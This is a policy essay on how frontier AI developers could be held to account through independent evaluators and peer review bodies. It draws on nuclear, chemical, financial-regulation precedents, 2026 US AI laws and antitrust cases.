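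The newer agreements improve on this, but some serious restrictions remain. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish that, though it could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the July incident involved such a model. Transluce will give its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see those results.

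A better safeguard is to let the evaluator read the unredacted report and judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers still have to trust METR, but they do not have to rely on the developer's word alone. A mutual review body could give its secretariat the same job.

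#### Secrets carried between companies

Developers also worry that evaluators will take what they learn at one company to another. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation could make employees less willing to speak honestly. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but few people have the necessary skills, and evaluators would lose the chance to compare companies.

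Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team evaluating Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them.

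METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI suggests that one evaluator can work with several competitors and still produce a useful report. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A developer's secrets are also safer with an evaluator than with a rival, because the rival would learn them by doing the review.

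#### Which conflicts disappear and which replace them

Using an outside evaluator such as METR reduces the conflicts of interest that arise when developers review each other. METR does not sell a chatbot, so it would not gain customers if Anthropic delayed a model. Anthropic will not later review METR's safety framework, so METR cannot expect leniency in return for its own. METR also shares little of the developers' interest in a low standard, because it has no weak pause rule of its own to defend.

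The developer usually chooses the evaluator. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a developer could misuse it to exclude a critic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much say over what assessors examine or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely matches what the assessors have published.

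Payment can create another conflict. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is more commercial. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, whereas The American Conservative's account suggested that the money was simply a fee from Anthropic to its evaluator. Anthropic is still paying for its own evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

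Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, could struggle to meet that standard if Anthropic became one of its largest clients. Goodfire looks more like a supplier to OpenAI than an inspector, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, according to ITPro. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

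Evaluators also have personal ties to developers. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board after the investigation ended, and that an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and people from frontier developers often make good evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods. These rules are sensible, but long waits between jobs would make skilled evaluators even scarcer.

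Reviewers' need for continued access is probably the hardest conflict to remove. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident began as a two-day visit to OpenAI and grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. According to The Indian Express, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

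This resembles a reviewer's fear of retaliation, except that the evaluator fears losing access instead of receiving a hostile review. A rival developer is less vulnerable to losing access, because Google can stay in business even if OpenAI never lets it review its models again. An evaluator that loses access to two or three developers may have very little left to evaluate.

A joint safety body could deal with many of these conflicts by applying the Gujarat rules to outside evaluators. The secretariat would draw an evaluator at random from an approved pool, pay it from a common fund, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. Contracts would guarantee access for several years, so a developer could not end an evaluator's access after a harsh report. Members would help write the criteria but would not read each other's confidential files.

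The main obstacle is a shortage of evaluators. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a ban on serving two companies at once would force one of them to find a replacement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Until there are more evaluators, a random draw would often be among only two or three organisations, some with recent ties to the developer under review.

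## What makes a member carry out a recommendation

Better rules for reviewers can make a report more honest, but its recommendations are still not binding. The reviewed company's board decides whether to act, and acting may cost money or delay a product. In the worked example of a pause rule, seven developers agreed that developer A should cut off access to a model within 24 hours of a confirmed test result, but only A's executives could switch the model off.

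A board can also have good reasons to refuse a recommendation, for instance if the reviewers misunderstood the company's systems. The review body can tell reasoned refusals from neglect by requiring a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. The UN's human rights reviews work this way, but states still acted on only about half of the recommendations they accepted. The body therefore also needs some way to press members to act on the recommendations they accept.

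| Lever | What happens to a member that does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up review | Reviewers return and report that nothing has changed | The member can ignore the second report too |
| Publicity | Customers, staff and journalists find out | Members may hide more from reviewers |
| Expulsion | The member loses its seat and whatever came with it | The body can no longer examine its worst member |
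| Insurance | Premiums rise, or the insurer withdraws cover | The member may be rich enough to go without |
| Customers | Large buyers demand the change or leave | Buyers may care more about ability and price |
| Regulator | Officials fine the member or halt its operations | Someone has to pass a law first |

These pressures add up. If lever $k$ has a probability $p_k$ of taking effect and would then cost the company $L_k$, a board that cared only about money would carry out a recommendation costing $c$ when

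$$c < \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Suppose a new safeguard would delay a model at a cost of $40 million. The company sees a 50% chance that bad publicity costs it $20 million and a 10% chance that it loses a customer worth $100 million. The expected loss from doing nothing is $20 million, so it refuses. If there is also a 30% chance that a regulator fines it $100 million, the expected loss rises to $50 million, so it complies. A follow-up review costs the company little by itself, but it raises the other probabilities because the press, customers and regulators can't react to a failure to comply unless they know about it.

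### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that the utilities learned from the accident that a disaster at any plant could end the whole industry.

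INPO's permanent staff, joined by experienced people on loan from other plants, spend about two weeks at a plant roughly every two years. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and read records. Between visits, INPO tracks data such as each plant's power output and number of events. A company can use the same system to compare its plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. When INPO finds a large enough gap during a visit or in the data, it writes it up as an area for improvement.

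INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but discloses them at a private annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant has done badly must therefore face peers who understand the subject and whose own businesses the plant endangers. Because the reports stay confidential, plant staff also have less reason to hide problems from reviewers.

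Members have financial reasons to comply, as well as the fear of embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, federal law requires every operator in the country to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. A utility with excellent plants can therefore lose a lot of money because another operator was careless.

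#### Peach Bottom

Even with these levers, INPO failed for years to change how Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The next year, an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, saw an operator dozing at the controls.

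On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric then drew up a recovery plan, which INPO considered inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter to the company's board about its management. The company's two most senior executives left soon afterwards, and the plant got permission to restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had also led to lawsuits between business partners, and the federal judge Gerry wrote that year that four companies with a long history of cooperation were suing one another.

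INPO's reviewers were good at their job and had recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown. But the company replaced its leaders only when the plant was earning nothing and the NRC controlled the restart. Pate's letter probably mattered, because in it he told the directors that management was at fault, not just a few operators sleeping on duty. The same letter probably would not have had the same effect in 1985, before the shutdown.

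Rees nevertheless judges INPO a success, and the industry's record did improve. American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earned more from plants that ran reliably.

AI developers lack several things that made INPO work. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so one utility's executives could criticise another's plant without anyone suspecting them of wanting its customers. AI developers compete directly, have no shared insurer, and in the United States need no licence to run a model. Insurance might be the easiest of these to copy. If developers founded a mutual insurer that paid for damage by any member's model, each would lose money when another's carelessness caused damage. But the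 insurer would have to set premiums with very little history of losses, and the richest developers might prefer to cover their own losses.

### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

The chemical industry ran a programme with much weaker ways of making members comply. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, responded later that decade with Responsible Care. Members had to sign principles and work towards meeting codes of practice covering areas such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's first decade, companies mostly assessed their own progress, and the association apparently never expelled one for breaking the codes.

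In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business, so that a large refinery wouldn't look worse than a small paint factory just because of its size.

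Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted some companies that wanted the reputation without the effort, and that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

The companies chose whether to join, so the comparison cannot prove that membership slowed any of them down. Outsiders may also have copied the members' methods, which would hide a real benefit. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later used a method designed to deal with self-selection and reached a similar result. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

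In contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that participation reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion costs the plant's owner a great deal, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Companies may follow good advice from their peers when it protects their own property and ignore it when it benefits other people.

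If AI developers behave similarly, they will readily adopt recommendations on preventing theft of model weights, since the weights are their most valuable asset. They will be slower to limit a profitable model whose misuse would mostly harm people outside the company. A review body should save its strongest forms of pressure for the second kind of recommendation. It should also check members' work itself, as the chemical association eventually did by making outside certification compulsory.

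### The FATF grey list: letting others impose the penalty

When a country has serious gaps in its defences against money laundering, the FATF can put it on its public grey list and agree a plan of reforms with deadlines, but it cannot fine the country. The list has included FATF members, such as Türkiye from October 2021 to June 2024 and South Africa from February 2023 to October 2025.

The financial penalty comes from banks and investors. The FATF encourages governments and banks to consider a country's grey-listing when they assess risk, but it doesn't tell banks or investors to avoid listed countries. Some banks respond by making extra checks on payments, and others decide the business isn't worth the effort.

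*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was gray-listed, or about $30 billion for a $400 billion economy. Foreign direct investment, such as a company building a factory abroad, fell by 3% of GDP.

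The FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which investors might avoid anyway, so the effect of a listing is hard to isolate. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose which of many other country characteristics to control for. This makes the estimate more credible, but the true effect could still be considerably smaller if something unmeasured influenced the result. A listing can also hurt people who had no part in the failure, such as a small exporter whose bank now takes weeks to process a payment.

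An AI body could publish a similar list of developers that had not fixed a serious fault by an agreed deadline. The body would not need power over those developers as long as their customers and suppliers consulted the list. Governments could refuse to buy from a listed developer, and hospitals or banks could do the same through their contracts. Cloud companies would have the most power, because developers depend on them for computing and sales. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft own large stakes in the developers they would have to turn away.

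The FATF also has an advantage because a bank can avoid a grey-listed country more easily than a company can leave an AI developer. The bank has well over a hundred other countries to do business with, while a company that has built its products on one developer's model has only a few alternatives of similar quality and may need months to switch.

### Where FINRA's powers come from

FINRA, the private body that polices American brokers, has powers that INPO and the FATF lack. Besides fining and expelling firms, it writes their rules, demands documents and testimony from them, and bars individuals from the industry.

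Expulsion gets its power from federal law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its later amendments let private associations of brokers register with the SEC, the federal securities regulator, and police their members. The law also requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to such an association, and FINRA is the only one for general brokers. An expelled broker therefore cannot keep trading with the public outside FINRA, the way an AI developer could keep operating after leaving a voluntary body.

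The SEC supervises FINRA closely in return. FINRA has to file its rules with the SEC, which must approve most of them before they take effect and can change them later. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review first.

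Without such a law, an AI body would have to rely on contracts. Members could agree in advance to hand over records, pay penalties, and each leave a deposit that the body would keep if they broke the rules. But a contract only binds the companies that sign it, and a member that dislikes the terms can leave when the contract expires. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start in this position because its founders intend to proceed without government oversight.

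#### The argument over a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis's proposal for a body modelled on FINRA attracted unusually broad support in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation achievable under the current administration.

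Legal powers are evidently of little use if an organisation hesitates to use them against the members that fund it, and critics see signs of this in FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to obey the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

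The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but wants a clear timetable for making it compulsory. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) are more concerned with funding and access. They compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the firms they rated. They also note that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

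They propose putting several years of funding and access to models, including those that a developer uses only internally, into the same agreement, so that a developer couldn't withdraw either without publicly breaking the contract. They would also pay for writing the standards entirely with money from outside the industry, although finding that money is an obvious problem. This division is sensible because a company that pays for the standard can influence every result, rather than just the one it could influence by paying for a test.

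### What binds AI developers in December 2026

American developers have made many promises this year, but few are enforceable. The table compares two voluntary agreements, a state law and a federal bill.

| | Status | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | An external auditor that each company hires | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None |
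| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill in Congress | A yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

#### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord in September 2026. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan reports that each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

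An outsider could check most of these commitments by asking for a contract or meeting minutes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no single method of testing, so the quality of the work will be much harder to judge. One company's auditor might read policies for a week while another's spends months testing models, and both companies could truthfully report that they had complied.

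The board committee is the most promising part. It receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and it has to make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. This gives the duty to people with the authority to carry it out. The reports also leave a written record that directors knew about a fault, which shareholders could use in court if the directors ignored it and the company suffered. A peer review body could send its recommendations to this committee instead of to the policy staff who usually represent a company at joint meetings.

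The administration has so far preferred to keep such commitments voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars interpreting the testing scheme as authorising mandatory licensing.

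#### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing where appropriate and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor Google signed it. A reviewer could hardly find a signatory in breach, since each company decides when testing is appropriate.

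#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If a large developer breaks its published safety framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. The developer must also normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

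The law could therefore make a peer recommendation enforceable. If developer A writes the 24-hour pause rule into its framework, California can penalise A for breaking it. But the risk of a penalty also gives A's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "We may consider pausing", which is almost impossible to violate.

The penalty is also small for a company of this size. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than two hours. Suspending its only product for a week would cost it around $96 million in revenue, so the threat of one maximum penalty would not be enough to make it stop. The publicity from a lawsuit might matter more.

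#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would go considerably further than California's law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

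A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

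Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. For the company with $5 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is almost three-quarters of its daily revenue, so most boards would take it seriously. The power over internal use would matter too, because OpenAI's July incident involved an unreleased model.

The bill has not become law and will probably change a good deal first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

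The revision also changes the bill's effect on states. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting, and it was aimed at laws like SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, and that the outline would let stronger state laws survive. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce this one.

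### When a member rewrites the policy under review

A developer can also escape a recommendation by changing the document it applies to. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework required the company to hold back or pause a model that crossed a danger threshold until the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework and dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

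A pause by one company does little good if its customers move to a less careful rival the same week, and Anthropic changed the policy openly. But the old commitment was most valuable when keeping it would be expensive. If a company can withdraw a promise as that situation approaches, other developers have little reason to rely on it when deciding how careful to be.

A company can pass a compliance review by lowering its standard. Suppose developer A adopts the 24-hour rule three months after its review and goes back to "may consider pausing" six months later. At the next review, examiners who compare A's conduct only with its current framework will find no breach, even if A left a dangerous model running for weeks.

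A body could guard against this by judging each decision by the version of the commitment in force when the company made it. It could also require members to announce a weaker commitment, say, 60 days before it takes effect. The secretariat could publish an assessment of the change during that period. SB 53 already requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the justification can come after the change, and nobody has to approve it.

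Members should remain free to correct mistakes. A threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a rule that slowed every revision would discourage developers from writing specific commitments. So the notice period could apply only to changes that reduce protection, and the secretariat could decide which changes do.

As a possible compromise, a developer could commit to pausing if its main competitors accepted the same rule and kept to it. This answers Anthropic's objection, but it makes compliance harder to judge, because whether one developer has to pause depends on what the others are doing. Each company would need trustworthy information about the others, which it could not get by reviewing itself.

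## Influence over competitors and the limits set by antitrust law

A developer that promises to pause if its competitors pause too is making an agreement with them about when to sell. Courts distrust such agreements because companies have often used them to raise prices or keep rivals out. A joint safety body can cause similar problems even if it never arranges a pause, because its members' decisions affect what other companies can sell.

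### What a seat on a safety body is worth

Peer review rules have to specify which models they cover. If each review costs a developer $5 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. If members set the threshold for coverage low enough to include the smaller company, they could drive it out of the market without finding anything wrong with its models.

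Members also choose the tests. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model passes it, as AI Central points out.

Whoever schedules the reviews can also delay a company's launch. If two developers want to launch in March and the review body has only one team of biologists, the scheduler decides which company waits until April. That company would find it hard to prove bias, because the team can't do both reviews at once.

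Reviewers also find out what competitors are planning. An engineer who tests an unreleased model learns what it does well and roughly when it will go on sale. Her employer can benefit even if she leaks nothing, because she may argue for finishing a similar feature sooner when she returns to her old job.

The body may also speak to governments on behalf of the whole industry. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards before it went any further, so their text could become the first draft of a law. Officials who hear a single position may not realise that smaller developers disagreed or were not consulted.

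Membership can also bring commercial benefits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, gave its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any public model. AI Central cites an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket that argued the exclusive access could violate antitrust law. Giving defenders a head start had a good safety reason, but security firms outside the consortium had to compete without the model.

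### Hydrolevel: a safety letter as a sales weapon

The US Supreme Court dealt with the misuse of a safety committee in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society, known as ASME, writes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted. The code required boilers to have a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell too low.

McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, sold a version that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel, so surging water would not trigger it unnecessarily. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, switched to Hydrolevel.

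McDonnell & Miller then obtained a letter from ASME:

1. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He drafted a question to ASME about whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code.
2. T. R. Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee and worked for a boiler insurer, suggested changes to the draft. Another McDonnell & Miller executive then sent it to ASME.
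3. An ASME employee, Bradford Hoyt, followed the usual routine and passed the question to Hardin.
4. Hardin prepared the answer without consulting the full subcommittee, which ASME's procedures allowed for an unofficial reply. It warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay.
5. Hoyt signed the answer and sent it out in ASME's name.

McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME told the company that the code did not prohibit time delays as such, but customers remained wary. James's part in drafting the question became public at a Senate hearing in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for their salvage value.

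Hydrolevel sued, and the other defendants settled. A jury found ASME liable for $3.3 million, which antitrust law triples, but an appeals court ordered the damages recalculated. ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The Supreme Court ruled against ASME six to three, holding that James and Hardin had acted with the society's apparent authority, meaning that outsiders reasonably took the letter as coming from ASME. Customers believed the letter because of ASME's reputation, and ASME was in the best position to stop its own officials from abusing that reputation. The dissenting justices thought it unfair to make a non-profit pay triple damages for volunteers who had acted for their own employers.

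Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose a member asks the Standards Authority whether a filter added after training counts as an adequate safeguard, knowing that a small competitor relies on such filters. The committee chair, who works for another founder, replies by letter that it does not. The letter names no company, but the member's sales staff show it to the competitor's customers.

A recusal rule that covered only votes would not have helped Hydrolevel, because nobody voted on the 1971 letter. A safety body should therefore apply its recusal rule to anyone who drafts a question or an answer, and publish their names. The body also has a financial reason to be careful, because the jury's award to Hydrolevel, even before tripling, exceeded the Frontier Model Forum's $3 million revenue in its 2025 financial year.

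### Allied Tube: packing a vote

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned companies that took over a vote on an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, which many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 the association was considering a proposal to approve Indian Head's plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wires, for use in buildings. An expert panel had accepted the proposal, but it still needed a majority at the association's annual meeting.

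Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife and staff who had nothing to do with electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Members at the meeting voted 394 to 390 to reject plastic conduit.

The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. Allied Tube also relied on a doctrine that protects companies that lobby governments together, even for selfish reasons. It argued that persuading the association counted as lobbying because governments routinely adopted the association's code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body and some of its members had a financial interest in the result. Indian Head's damages of $3.8 million, again before tripling, covered the sales it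 lost because the code left out its product.

But the damages did not cover any harm caused by governments that wrote the code into law. So if a joint safety body persuades Congress to adopt a standard that only the body's founders can meet, a smaller developer may have little remedy under antitrust law.

In an AI body with three founders, companies with shared commercial interests would hold most of the votes from the start. This is a larger danger than members recruiting relatives to win a vote, because the fire association at least had hundreds of other voters. An AI body could reserve seats for customers, independent scientists and smaller developers, and require support from more than one of these groups to change a standard.

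### Sharing warnings, reviewing policies and agreeing on pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few types, such as price-fixing, automatically and without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually belong to this second group, explains Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

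| Activity | Example | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warning rivals about a new jailbreak | Usually lawful if companies leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Reviewing policies | Recommending a clearer pause rule | Depends on what reviewers learn and whether members must comply |
| Agreeing on pace or release dates | Promising not to train models beyond a set level | High risk; a court might refuse to consider the safety argument |

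Threat information is the easiest kind for competitors to share under antitrust law. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed exchanges of technical details, such as the signs of a particular attack, unlikely to raise concerns. Warnings about AI jailbreaks are similar to this kind of information.

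Policy reviews are harder to classify. Suppose reviewers recommend that developer A cut off access to a model within 24 hours of a confirmed dangerous test result. If A's board considers the advice and adopts the rule on its own, the legal risk is probably low. If seven developers sign the same rule and fine anyone who breaks it, they have agreed with competitors on when to withdraw their products. The risk also depends on what reviewers see. Sharing the text of a safety framework is fairly harmless, but competitors are not supposed to discuss an unreleased model's abilities or launch date.

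An agreement on the pace of development carries the most antitrust risk. Felstead analyses a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it.

The legal risk depends on how firmly developers commit themselves:

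- **Voluntary pauses:** each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- **A shared auditor:** each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's model off the market.
- **A formal agreement:** the developers promise each other to pause. A court might condemn this automatically as a limit on output.

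The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a joint pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Peer review has the same problem, because stronger enforcement of its recommendations could increase the legal risk.

Safety may not be a defence even if a court agrees to weigh costs and benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought the product, but no company can count on that.

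### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October the requests had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown.

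#### The Senate proposal

The Senate already had a proposal for an exemption. On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Record printed in full. It would have exempted two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with listed AI risks, including help with biological weapons, loss of control over a system, and theft by a hostile state.
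- Companies could also coordinate to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first notified the attorney general in writing of the risk and the proposed restriction.

The first exemption covered evaluating and testing as well as sending warnings, so it would probably have covered a peer review of a rival's safeguards against biological weapons, but probably not a review of whether its chatbot flatters users. A company relying on either exemption in court would have had to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

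The second exemption, for coordinated delays, had weaker protections. The amendment ruled out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts under the exemption for sharing information, but not under this one. Companies had to notify the attorney general about a delay but did not need approval. Two large cloud companies might therefore have agreed to limit the deployment of a third company's model and defended this as a safety measure. They would still have had to prove that safety was their motive, but perhaps only after years of litigation that the third company could not afford.

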